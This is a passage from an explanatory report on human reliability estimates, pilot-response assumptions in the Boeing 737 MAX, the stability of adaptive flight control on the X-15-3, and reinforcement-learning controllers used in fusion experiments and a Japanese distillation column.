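| Low experience and high stress | 0.20 | 0.006 | 0.21 |
| Low experience, high stress and a poor display | 0.67 | 0.057 | 0.73 |
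| The same three problems, but an hour to respond | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.026 |

Two competent analysts could easily disagree about whether a display is "poor", and that rating alone moves the result from 0.21 to 0.73. Time has an even larger effect, because SPAR-H divides the probability of a diagnosis error by 100 when the operator has more than half an hour and more than twice the normal time. This is hard to reconcile with the accident at the Milford Haven refinery, where five hours were not enough for the operators to diagnose the problem.

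SPAR-H also adjusts for people who influence each other. Suppose an operator and the supervisor who checks the operator's work would each miss one alarm in 10 when working alone. If their errors were independent, both would miss one alarm in 100. If the analyst judges them highly dependent, the supervisor's error probability after an operator error rises to (1 + 0.1) / 2, or 0.55. Both then miss about one alarm in 18, so the supervisor prevents far fewer missed alarms than an equally reliable independent device would.

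Many of these numbers go back to THERP, a method Swain and Guttmann published in 1983. Serious accidents are too rare to supply error rates directly. The data the NRC has collected for its newer methods come from plants, simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement. Ekanem (2013), in *A Model-Based Human Reliability Analysis Methodology (Phoenix Method)*, criticised the field for poor consistency and reproducibility, which contributed to variable results. An estimate of 0.026 should therefore be read as "probably a few per cent, if the ratings are right", because the method is not precise enough to support the second significant digit.

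The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's IDHEAS-ECA method covers psychology in more detail. Analysts consider separately how people detect a problem, understand it, decide, act and coordinate with other teams. This should make it easier to see why an estimate is high, but it doesn't supply missing data. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) identifies two important gaps. One is how errors depend on each other, which the supervisor's 0.55 is meant to capture. The other is errors of commission, in which an operator takes a harmful action rather than omitting a useful one.

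Older data on operator error are less relevant to new control rooms. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room With Plant Technology*, cite a study in which a digital control room made information easier to gather but mistaken mouse clicks and data entry errors more likely. They argue that automation and AI will require new methods of estimating human error.

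More automation does not necessarily reduce an operator's workload. In a simulator study by Lin and colleagues, students rated their workload at 22 out of 100 when the automation needed their approval, and 25 when it acted unless they vetoed it. Novices working alone do not represent a licensed crew well, but the result gives analysts no reason to lower their estimate of operator error just because the automation does more.

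### No credit in the first minutes

For some nuclear accidents, designers avoid estimating the operators' probability of failure by assuming that they do nothing at first. In German and British practice, this period is generally about 30 minutes. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 instead sets minimum times that depend on the kind of event and how many actions the operators must take. During this period, automatic systems alone have to keep the reactor safe. In the tank calculation, this assumption would mean setting the operator's failure probability to 1.

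Operators know least in the first minutes. A reactor shutdown sets off many alarms at once, and the crew has to work out which of them matter before choosing a procedure. A design that requires a correct action in the third minute relies on a diagnosis made under the worst conditions. Allowing half an hour before operators must act also gives a second person time to check the diagnosis.

The rule limits what designers may assume, but operators may still act in the first half hour, and they can do harm. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the emergency water within about five minutes. Assuming that operators do nothing covers the case where they act too slowly, but designers still have to consider operators quickly doing the wrong thing.

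The rule also costs money, since automatic systems must cover everything a person might have done. The expense is easier to justify for a reactor than for a petrol tank with a cheap, simple trip.

### Three seconds: the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft designers can't give pilots half an hour to respond. Boeing followed guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that pilots would respond within three seconds when it assessed MCAS, the software that could push the 737 MAX's nose down. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from the Indonesian investigation of the first crash, and NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explain the rest of the reasoning.

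MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice an unwanted movement and pull back on the control column. They would then trim the aircraft with electric switches, moving the stabiliser until the column needed no steady force. If the unwanted movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure and cut off power to the stabiliser's motor.

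Based on these assumptions about pilots, Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours, whereas a hazardous one must be rarer than once in 10 million. The assumptions also helped determine how many sensors the software used, because the lower classification meant that Boeing did not have to do the detailed fault analysis that might have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor.

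Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating the faulty sensor, so the pilots didn't face the other warnings that a faulty sensor produces. According to KNKT, the tests covered a movement of 0.6 degrees, but Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after that change. Boeing also judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one, because it expected pilots to trim fully each time.

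### What the crews faced

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a sensor that overstated the angle between the wing and the oncoming air by about 21 degrees. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds.

The captain pulled back in less than two seconds, so he met the three-second assumption. But he was responding to the force on the column, not to MCAS, which his manuals did not mention. He used the trim switches only after the ten seconds had passed. MCAS activated again five seconds after he stopped trimming, and it later activated more than 20 times in six minutes.

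The stabiliser movements stopped and restarted, unlike the continuous movement of the runaway stabiliser that pilots had learned about. The shaking column may also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel. The captain kept control until he handed the aircraft to the first officer, who did not trim enough to cancel each movement. The column force reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75. All 189 people on board died.

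A different crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft on its previous flight. They needed three minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to find the solution and cut off the motor. An extra pilot in the cockpit had warned them that the aircraft was diving. The captain's written report did not mention the shaking column or the cut-off switches, so the maintenance staff and the next crew lacked the most useful information.

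After the crash, the FAA ordered that the flight manual describe the symptoms and emphasise the cut-off switches. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 discussed those switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was already trimmed so far nose-down that following the procedure was not enough, and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder showed electric trim working again, which suggests that someone had switched the motor back on. MCAS activated once more, and all 157 people on board died.

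KNKT points out that the required probability analysis leaves out human error, even though designers often rely on the crew to deal with a failure. It counts 25 false stall warnings, mostly from this type of sensor, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, or about one in 10 million hours. As an illustration, if crews failed to cope with one in 10 such faults on the MAX, there would be about one crash every 100 million hours, while aviation rules normally aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Three crews faced the fault on these flights, and two of them crashed.

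### What changed

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once for each high-angle event, and limited its authority so that pilots could always overcome it with the column. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 with new simulator training. These changes make the aircraft depend much less on pilots diagnosing a fault quickly.

US law goes further by requiring MAX aircraft to have a synthetic angle-of-attack system and a way to shut off stall and overspeed alerts (Federal Register, 2025). The requirement applies to newly built aircraft from one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, and to all MAX aircraft in operation from three years after certification. Pilots would then be able to silence false alerts like those the Lion Air crews faced.

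Progress on the assumptions themselves has been slower. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure can produce, and that the FAA develop proper methods for checking how pilots respond. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by the manufacturers' association GAMA, found still no guidance on how to validate such assumptions. It also reproduces a law that ordered an expert review of the assumptions, including those about response times.

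The FAA (2024) issued a rule to make system safety assessments more comprehensive and consistent. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the agency aimed to revise its guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025. That December, GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) addressed which pilots should take part in tests. This concern is sensible because the reactions of a test pilot who expects a failure are a poor guide to those of an airline crew that does not.

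### Who takes the blame

According to DW, the Indonesian investigators told the victims' families that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had been consistent with industry guidelines but wrong.

In a 2019 paper that The Straits Times quotes, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this risk the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In Elish's account, the person in a complex automated system may absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails, whether or not anyone intended this.

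The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits her argument fairly well. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator bore some of the blame, but Uber's decisions to remove safeguards affected every car in the test fleet.

Blaming the operator can also leave the cause in place. If Lion Air had dismissed its pilots' performance as incompetence and Boeing had changed nothing, the next crew with a faulty sensor would have faced the same problem.

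There is still a good case for keeping a person answerable. Someone has to have the authority to stop a plant, and people are more likely to use that authority if they know they will have to explain why they didn't stop it. Victims also need someone to question who can't simply blame the software. If nobody is answerable, a company has less reason to find out what went wrong. However, the experiments on accountability and automation bias gave mixed results, so making operators answerable is no substitute for a design that lets them succeed.

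The person held responsible need not be the operator. Responsibility should depend on what each person could know and control, regardless of the law on human oversight. A terminal operator who ignores a clear, working alarm should have to explain why. If the alarm didn't sound because it relied on the same stuck gauge as the controller, the person questioned should be whoever approved the analysis that assumed the operator would respond to it.

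## How control engineers judge new control methods

Designers of controllers make assumptions about the plant. A controller that works very well on a model may oscillate on the real plant because a valve is stronger or a measurement arrives later than in the model. Control engineers therefore judge a new method largely by how wrong its model can be before the plant goes out of control. Several of the methods researchers most admire do badly on this test or are hard to test at all, and industry has been slow to use them.

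### Three kinds of controller

The most common controller is PID, which adds together a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. On the petrol tank, the proportional term opens the inlet valve further as the level drops further below the target. Suppose it admits 1,000 cubic metres an hour for each metre of shortfall. This figure is the controller's gain, which measures how strongly it reacts to an error. If road tankers draw 300 cubic metres an hour, the level settles 30 centimetres below the target, because inflow matches outflow only at that shortfall. The integral term removes the remaining error by opening the valve a little more for as long as the level is below the target. The derivative term responds to how fast the level is changing, and eases the valve shut before the level reaches the target.

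In a 2011 survey of process control, Craig, Aldrich and colleagues write that PID has succeeded because it works reasonably well in most applications, engineers can usually install it without a process model, and it is fairly easy to tune.

Model predictive control does need a model. At the terminal, it would use the delivery schedule and the tankers' bookings to predict the level over the next eight hours for different inflows, then choose the cheapest sequence of inflows that keeps the level below the alarm mark. It would carry out only the first step, then measure the level again and repeat the calculation a few minutes later. This method can handle many valves at once and take their limits into account. In refineries it usually sets the targets for PID loops, which control the valves. According to one vendor's figures, cited by Craig and colleagues, advanced control increases throughput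 by 3–5% and reduces fuel use by 3–5%.

An adaptive controller changes its own gains during operation. This is attractive when the system it controls changes a lot, as an aircraft does when it climbs into air too thin for its tail to work. The usual alternative is gain scheduling, in which engineers work out suitable gains for each speed and altitude beforehand and store them in a table. A good table requires good data about the aircraft, which engineers hoped adaptive control would not need.

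### Stability margins

Feedback can cause oscillation as well as suppress it. If the tank's gauge shows the level half an hour late and the controller uses only the proportional term, the level swings above and below the target, as it does when an out-of-practice operator corrects too late.

With a gain of 1,000, each swing is smaller than the one before. At about 3,140 the swings stop shrinking, and above that they grow until the valve reaches its limits. The loop therefore has a gain margin of about 3.1, the factor by which the gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. Its delay margin is 94 minutes, which is how late the gauge could run at a gain of 1,000 before the swings stopped shrinking.

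Engineers want these margins because the calculation depends on a model that may be wrong. If the valve admits twice as much petrol as specified, the loop's gain is double the calculated value. A common rule for aircraft requires the loop to stay stable if its gain doubles, or if its corrections arrive an eighth of an oscillation late.

The standard margins apply to linear controllers, which react twice as strongly to an error twice as large. An adaptive controller doesn't behave like that, because its gain depends on what has just happened. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) calls the lack of guarantees on performance and robustness the major obstacle to using adaptive control in safety-critical flight.

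### What industry uses, and why it is cautious

In 2018 the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) asked the 77 members of its industry committee how much impact each method had had in practice, and 66 replied (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020, *Industry engagement with control research*). The table shows some of the results. Robust control, in the fourth row, means designing for a stated range of errors in the model.

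| Method | High impact now | Low or no impact now | High impact expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 91% | 0% | 78% |
| System identification (fitting a model to data) | 65% | 5% | 72% |
| Model predictive control | 62% | 11% | 85% |
| Robust control | 26% | 35% | 42% |
| Nonlinear control | 21% | 44% | 42% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 38% | 44% |

The committee had included PID only as a benchmark. Robust, nonlinear and adaptive control, which Samad and colleagues call the "crown jewels" of control theory, all scored far below predictive control. Predictive control came from industrial practice rather than university research. An earlier survey by the committee gave similar results.

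These are opinions rather than counts of installed controllers. Samad (2018), in *IFAC Industry Committee*, lists slightly more academics than industry employees among the members. Only 9% of members from the process industries saw a high impact from adaptive control, compared with 29% from aerospace and 30% from the car industry, but the car industry figure is three people out of ten. Companies also keep some successful applications secret, so the survey may understate what the less popular methods have achieved.

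Certification is one reason for industry's caution. In commercial aviation, checking a controller often takes longer than designing it. Samad and colleagues report that airliners still fly with gain-scheduled PID controllers, although engineers use advanced methods to design and verify them. Another reason is the cost of correcting a mistake. A chemical reactor can earn tens of millions of dollars a year, which easily pays for an engineer on site to adjust its controller. A car maker installs the same program in perhaps hundreds of thousands of cars, and a fault means a recall.

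Maintenance adds to the expense. Samad and colleagues estimate that a plant with more than ten thousand battery-powered wireless sensors could need several full-time workers just to replace the batteries. A predictive controller also needs someone to update its model when the plant changes, and Craig and colleagues note that the number of loops per control engineer has risen rapidly.

The people who operate the plant also have to accept the controller. Some of the most detailed evidence on operator acceptance comes from the pilots of an experimental aircraft.

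### The X-15's adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A bomber dropped it at 45,000 feet, and it climbed out of the atmosphere and then glided back to a dry lake bed in California. The third of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the Minneapolis-Honeywell MH-96. The controller had to work as air pressure on the tail ranged from almost nothing to about 1,900 pounds per square foot.

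The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation. A simple model calculated how a well-behaved aircraft would respond, and the controller multiplied the difference between that response and the real one by its gain. The system raised the gain until the control surfaces began to tremble slightly at a known frequency, then tried to hold it there. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe the aim as a gain margin of nearly zero in the loop that moves the surfaces, which gives the highest usable gain at all times. Instead of keeping a safety margin, the design in effect relied on detecting the tremble in time to lower the gain before the oscillation grew.

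That measurement could be too high or too low. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contained some of the same frequency as the tremble, so they lowered the gain even when nothing was oscillating. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and mask the tremble, which made the gain rise too far.

Even so, the aircraft flew well. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), pilots rated its adaptive controller about the same as the fixed-gain version in the other two aircraft for most of a flight, and better outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. The adaptive controller's high gain damped the aircraft's oscillations before it reached denser air. With the fixed-gain version, the oscillations often persisted, and a pilot who tried to stop them by hand could easily make them worse.

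Thompson and Welsh report that the pilots distrusted the system at first, came to appreciate it with experience, and in some cases distrusted it again after it had "bitten" them. All of them worried about how much authority it had. They also missed familiar cues, such as the change in balance that normally lets a pilot feel the landing gear come down, which the controller cancelled. The aircraft felt solid until it went out of control, much as the tank's level stays on target while petrol leaks out.

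Thompson and Welsh blame this on the rate-command feature, not the adaptation, so a non-adaptive controller could have the same fault. Thompson (2000), in *Flight Research*, describes an F-111 with similar controls in which a fuel-system malfunction moved the centre of gravity too far back. The pilot did not know this until the aircraft went out of control.

The X-15-3's 39th flight, on 13 January 1965, was a clear warning. The aircraft was holding a steady 4 g at more than five times the speed of sound, and the pilot was not moving the stick. Nothing lowered the gain, so it drifted to its maximum. When the pilot next made an input, the tail surfaces swung through 10 degrees each way, and the aircraft was essentially out of control in pitch and roll until the gain came down.

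Engineers could not reproduce this on their simulator until they held the gain at its maximum by hand. The simulator's hydraulic pumps were weaker than the aircraft's, and its electronics were noisier, which kept the gain from sticking there. They found that the pilot could correct the problem by turning the gain down manually. Thompson writes that they made no specific fix to the system and kept flying.

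### The loss of the X-15-3

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the 65th flight of the X-15-3. Major Michael Adams flew it on 15 November 1967, with a planned peak altitude of about 250,000 feet and a full schedule of experiments.

One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in the right wing-tip pod began to arc, and the arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Managers had not required environmental tests of the equipment because they did not consider it critical to flight. Data published by Thompson and Welsh show that the noise repeatedly lowered the controller's gain and slowed its recovery. Adams reported warning lights for the computer and instruments that supplied his flight data, and later reported that he had lost his pitch and roll dampers.

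During an experiment, he rocked the wings further than planned, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. He had switched his main attitude display to a mode pilots used only occasionally. Barshi and colleagues find signs that he later responded to it as if it were in the normal mode. Ground control had acknowledged the warning lights but kept telling him he was in good shape.

At the top of its climb, the aircraft was pointing well away from its direction of travel. At 10:33:39 Adams said that the controls seemed "squirrelly", and 22 seconds later he said that he was in a spin. After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the tail surfaces back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees a second. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

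The gain was too high for the thickening air, and the surfaces could not keep up with the commands, so each correction arrived late and added to the next swing. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so saturation in one left no control for the other.

Thompson says that Adams knew about this problem and its cure but, for unknown reasons, did not apply it. The reasons seem less mysterious after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Adams was upside down and just out of a spin, and he had 17 seconds to recognise the oscillation and turn the gain down. Barshi and colleagues think that he forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he took manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in space, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. They also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear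 signs of trouble.

Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads produced by the controller's oscillation, though the oscillation did not cause the spin. Nobody knows whether Adams would have recovered from the dive without the oscillation.

### Warnings from theory

No one had proved that the MH-96 would stay stable, and some engineers responded to the accident by looking for better mathematics. By the 1970s engineers could calculate an "optimal" controller, which minimises a chosen combination of error and control effort for a given model. If such a controller can measure everything relevant about the plant, it has generous margins and tolerates an actuator that is barely more than half as strong as the model says, or many times stronger. But it usually has to estimate some quantities from a few noisy measurements. *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, which John Doyle published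 in 1978, showed that a controller relying on such estimates has no guaranteed margins.

Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two variables. The controller has a gain f and the estimator a gain d, and both follow from the designer's choices. The loop becomes unstable if the actuator's true strength exceeds the model's by a factor of more than 1 + 1/(d × f). If both gains are 10, that factor is 1.01, so an actuator 2% too strong makes the loop unstable. So does one 10% too weak. The design is therefore useless with almost any real actuator, even though it is optimal for the model. Many optimal controllers have good margins, but after Doyle's paper engineers had to check each one.

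In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs and three colleagues did something similar with adaptive control. Other researchers had already proved that certain adaptive algorithms were stable, as long as the plant was no more complicated than the designer assumed. Rohrs's team took a plant that responds over about a second and added a well-damped part roughly 15 times faster, which an engineer might reasonably ignore. Some fast command signals, or a small persistent disturbance, then made the adaptive gains drift until the loop became unstable. With the disturbance, the controller could work well for a long time before becoming unstable. The X-15-3 used a different algorithm, but its gain had also drifted quietly during the steady flight of January 1965.

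Defenders of adaptive control objected that the troublesome signals were badly chosen. Researchers also found remedies, such as limiting how far the gains can drift. These extend the proofs to more plants, but each proof still has conditions that a real plant may not meet.

Gunter Stein, one of Rohrs's co-authors, gave a lecture in 1989 called *Respect the Unstable*, which was published in 2003. It concerns unstable plants, such as some fighter aircraft, which diverge from their operating point unless controlled. Stein used a result from the 1940s by Hendrik Bode, who showed that feedback suppressing disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. In an unstable plant, the amplification must exceed the suppression, by a larger margin the faster the plant diverges.

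Actuator limits add another danger. Suppose a deviation of x degrees grows at x degrees per second, and the actuator can reduce it by at most one degree per second. The actuator can correct a deviation of half a degree. Beyond one degree, the deviation grows faster than the actuator can reduce it, and no algorithm can recover the plant. Stein's examples included the Chernobyl reactor and the crash of a prototype Gripen fighter.

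### Would a modern controller have saved the aircraft?

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky claim that with a modern adaptive controller, all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have ended "without incident". They simulated the aircraft with a reconstruction of its MH-96 controller, and 80 seconds into the flight they cut the effectiveness of the right tail surface by 80%. The aircraft drifted off its heading, left its path and spun. After the same failure, it completed the flight almost normally with their own controller, which has a proof of stability.

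This is good evidence that the new controller handles a weakened tail surface better than the old one did, but poor evidence about the accident. The assumed 80% loss stands in for electrical noise, which in reality lowered the controller's gains and upset the pilot's instruments. An ordinary PID loop, which cannot misread a display, replaces the pilot and follows the planned speed and altitude. Adams's wing-rocking was excessive, but the simulated wing-rocking was not. The simulated aircraft also never recovered from its spin, whereas the real aircraft began oscillating after it recovered.

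The description of the model includes a limit on how far the tail surfaces can move but mentions none on how fast, and in the real oscillation they were moving at their maximum speed. The new controller also relies on measurements of the angles at which the air meets the aircraft. NASA describes the X-15's indications of these angles as unreliable at high altitude, and on the day of the accident Adams was getting them from a computer whose malfunction light was on. The designers built the controller around ten operating points along the planned path, so it is doubtful how far the proof applies to an aircraft that is already spinning.

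"Without incident" is too strong. *The X-15 Airplane* (Dana, 1993) describes two landing accidents, one of which crushed three of the pilot's vertebrae. Both followed engine failures, which no flight controller could have fixed. The abstract of the journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is worded more carefully, discussing only how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash. A fairer test would add the electrical noise and the limit on how fast the control surfaces can move, and put pilots in the simulator.

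### Overreliance by designers

Designers, like operators, can depend on a system more than its reliability justifies. They do so when they trust a method outside the model for which it works. An engineer would make this mistake by installing Doyle's optimal controller without checking its margins, or by taking the X-15 simulation as proof that the new controller could recover from any spin. Designers are probably more tempted to do this with controllers that learn from data, because they may not have an explicit model whose limits they could check.

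Designers also rely too much on a system when they treat successful flights as proof that it is safe. After the incident of January 1965, the X-15-3 flew 25 more times and landed safely each time, with the known instability still in the system. In all, it made 64 safe flights before the accident. An aircraft that crashes on average once in 50 flights has a better than one in four chance of flying 64 times without a crash.

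NASA's 1971 report described the instability and the loss of the aircraft but still called the system "reliable and fail-safe". It counted only two lasting failures that affected performance in 65 flights, but this count covered only broken parts. When the gain rose too high, the parts were working as designed. MCAS on the 737 MAX also worked as designed. In both cases, the designers relied on the pilot to correct a dangerous failure within seconds.

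Thompson, an X-15 pilot, expected predictions of an aircraft's aerodynamic behaviour to be wrong by 25–30%, so his team varied each predicted value by 100–200% in the simulator to find out how much error the aircraft could tolerate. He also wanted pilots of research aircraft to be able to change a powerful controller's gain in flight. Dana, another X-15 pilot, advised designers to keep every margin they could get, even if that reduced performance, and to raise the top speed in small steps. The X-15 programme had typically used steps of half the speed of sound.

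### What caution costs

Rejecting new methods also does harm, although that harm doesn't appear in accident reports. Craig and colleagues put the typical savings from advanced control in refining and petrochemicals at 10–20% of costs, and a plant that never tries advanced control forgoes them. Pharmaceutical manufacturers that changed their control method had to have the process certified again, so approved processes were effectively locked until the US Food and Drug Administration relaxed its approach. Some of those processes must have been worse than the ones engineers could have installed.

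The loss of the X-15-3 is a weak reason to reject adaptive control for good. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only loss of a crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Few crewed vehicles have had such a system, so this record is limited evidence that adaptive control is safe. The possible benefit is large, because a controller that adjusts to a jammed or missing control surface could save an aircraft that a fixed controller would lose.

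Later flight tests revived the idea, mostly where a failure would kill no one. In December 1998 Boeing and the US Air Force flew an adaptive controller on the X-36, a small remotely piloted aircraft without a tail, and simulated failures of its control surfaces. Boeing also developed an adaptive autopilot for guided bombs. Around 2010 NASA tested simplified adaptive controllers on a piloted F/A-18, which could switch back to its standard controls if the experiment went wrong. These tests showed that adaptive control can work in flight, but not that it is safe enough for an airliner.

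A fixed PID controller with a good margin is enough for a petrol tank, because the tank has the same surface area at every level and its valve changes slowly. An adaptive controller would perform hardly any better, and it could drift.

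## Controllers that learn from data: how they work, where they run and how they fail

A fixed controller is enough for the petrol tank, but some plants still have valves that operators adjust by hand because no conventional controller has managed them well. For such jobs, a few companies now use controllers that learn their behaviour from data or by trial and error, rather than having an engineer specify it. Published results from real equipment are good, though there are few installations and the companies involved supply most of the evidence. Language models that diagnose faults and choose corrections have also done well, but mostly in simulation.

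### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score, and gradually learns to favour actions that lead to higher scores. To train such a program for the petrol tank, an engineer would first build a simulator. Every simulated minute, the program reads the state, meaning the level, the flows in and out, and the tankers booked for the next few hours. It then takes an action, such as opening the inlet valve 2% further. The simulator calculates the new level, and a scoring rule returns a reward, perhaps one point if the level is within 10 centimetres of the target and minus 1,000 points if the tank overflows. This repeats until the simulated delivery ends, and then another begins.

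At first the program acts almost at random and the tank overflows constantly, which is the main reason for training in a simulator. Many programs use two neural networks. One estimates the total reward that will follow from an action. The other chooses the action, and training shifts it towards choices with higher estimates. The result is a policy, a rule that turns any state into an action. Engineers usually freeze the policy before they install it, so unlike the X-15-3's adaptive controller, it doesn't change during operation.

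The total usually gives less weight to later rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a simulated tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to confine very hot gas, or plasma. The policy acts every millisecond, and each millisecond of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%, so a reward 100 milliseconds away counts for 37% of its value. If the tank's program acted every minute with the same 1% discount per action, an overflow at the end of an eight-hour delivery would count for less than 1% of its full penalty when the program made its first decision. If the program acted every 15 minutes, the overflow would count for 72%.

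The scoring rule also has to combine several aims. Adishchev and colleagues give the plasma's current, density and shape separate scores from 0 to 1, then combine them with a formula that gives the most weight to the lowest score. If two scores are 0.9 and 0.3, their average is 0.6, but the formula gives 0.33. The policy therefore can't make up for a bad shape with a very accurate current.

Finally, the policy has to work on a plant that differs from the simulator. Engineers can vary the simulator's properties during training so that the policy doesn't depend on the exact behavior of one valve or pump. They can also compare its choices with those of experienced operators before connecting it to the plant.

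### Learned models and language models

The term "AI control" also covers predictive control with a learned model. The model only makes predictions, such as the level that a given inflow will produce, and an optimiser chooses the inflow. An engineer can write a limit, such as the alarm level, directly into the optimiser and can check each prediction against what happened next. With a reinforcement-learning policy, the search happens during training and the trained policy then outputs an action directly, which is faster but often leaves the engineer no prediction to check.

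A language model learns mainly from text and usually has no training on the plant in question. Other software describes the plant's state to it in words and numbers, and it returns advice or a command. A reply can take seconds or minutes, so designers place the model above the ordinary controllers, where it might change a target or start a standby pump. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model as a planner, and a separate program checks each proposal before the plant acts on it.

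### Fusion experiments

Tokamaks are a demanding test for a learned controller because instabilities in the plasma can grow within milliseconds. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Jonas Degrave and colleagues from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained policies entirely in a simulator and then ran them on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The policies sent commands to 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second and held the plasma in several shapes. At one point they kept two separate plasmas in the machine at once.

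Two papers from 2024 extended this work. Brendan Tracey and colleagues improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65% in simulation, cut training time to a third or less, and tested the new policies on TCV. Jaemin Seo and colleagues used a policy on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to adjust the heating and the plasma's shape to avoid an instability that can end a discharge. They trained it on a model fitted to earlier discharges, so errors in that model could have affected the policy.

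No operator can supervise decisions at this speed. In the TCV experiments, physicists chose the targets beforehand, a conventional controller formed the plasma, and the policy took over at a set time. If the policy fails, the experimenters normally lose only a discharge that would have lasted a couple of seconds. That makes a tokamak a good place to try a new controller, but success there is little evidence of how well a policy would work through a year of wear and changing weather.

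Adishchev and colleagues list later demonstrations of magnetic control on DIII-D and on the Chinese tokamaks EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U. Most earlier work controlled a plasma that already had the desired shape. Their own policy has the harder task of enlarging a small plasma that rests against EAST's inner wall and pulling it off the wall. It has done this only in simulation, and they intend it for planning experiments offline.

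In 1,024 simulated tests, the policy got the plasma off the wall in 86% of cases and still had it off the wall at the end of the 1.2-second run in 58%. Adishchev and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to targets with high current in a narrow plasma, which may be physically impossible without extra heating. This explanation is plausible for the highest currents, where only 28% of runs succeeded to the end. But about a quarter of the runs at lower currents also failed, accounting for roughly four in ten of all failures.

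### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The best-documented industrial case is a distillation column at a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by the chemical company JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant had tried and failed to automate these valves with conventional methods, partly because the weather kept changing the temperature.

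Yokogawa, which makes control systems, trained a policy in a simulator of the plant. Engineers then checked the policy against live data and past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong (Yokogawa, 2022). They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. For the next six months, the policy only gave advice. Operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the settings they accepted into the control system by hand, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

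From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the policy controlled the valves directly for 840 consecutive hours. Fixed rules limited its commands, and the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed in place. The operators only monitored it and never took over. All of the product met its specification.

Some operators were tempted to take over, however. During the 35 days, a member of the production team received several phone calls asking whether it was all right to stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways the operators had not thought of. Bainbridge described a similar problem, in which a person has to judge decisions that a computer makes using different criteria. The operators couldn't tell from the valve movements whether the policy was right, but they could see whether the level was staying where it should.

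A revised version of the policy took over in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS would formally adopt the system, which had been in control for almost a year. In its first year, the system handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and used about 40% less steam than manual control. An ENEOS manager said in 2026 that it had run for more than four years without problems caused by the policy. The controllers at the Fadhili gas plant came later.

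These figures come from companies that want the technology to succeed, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The 40% figure is measured against people adjusting valves by hand, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning beats a well-designed predictive controller. Still, four years of routine production is far better evidence than a demonstration.

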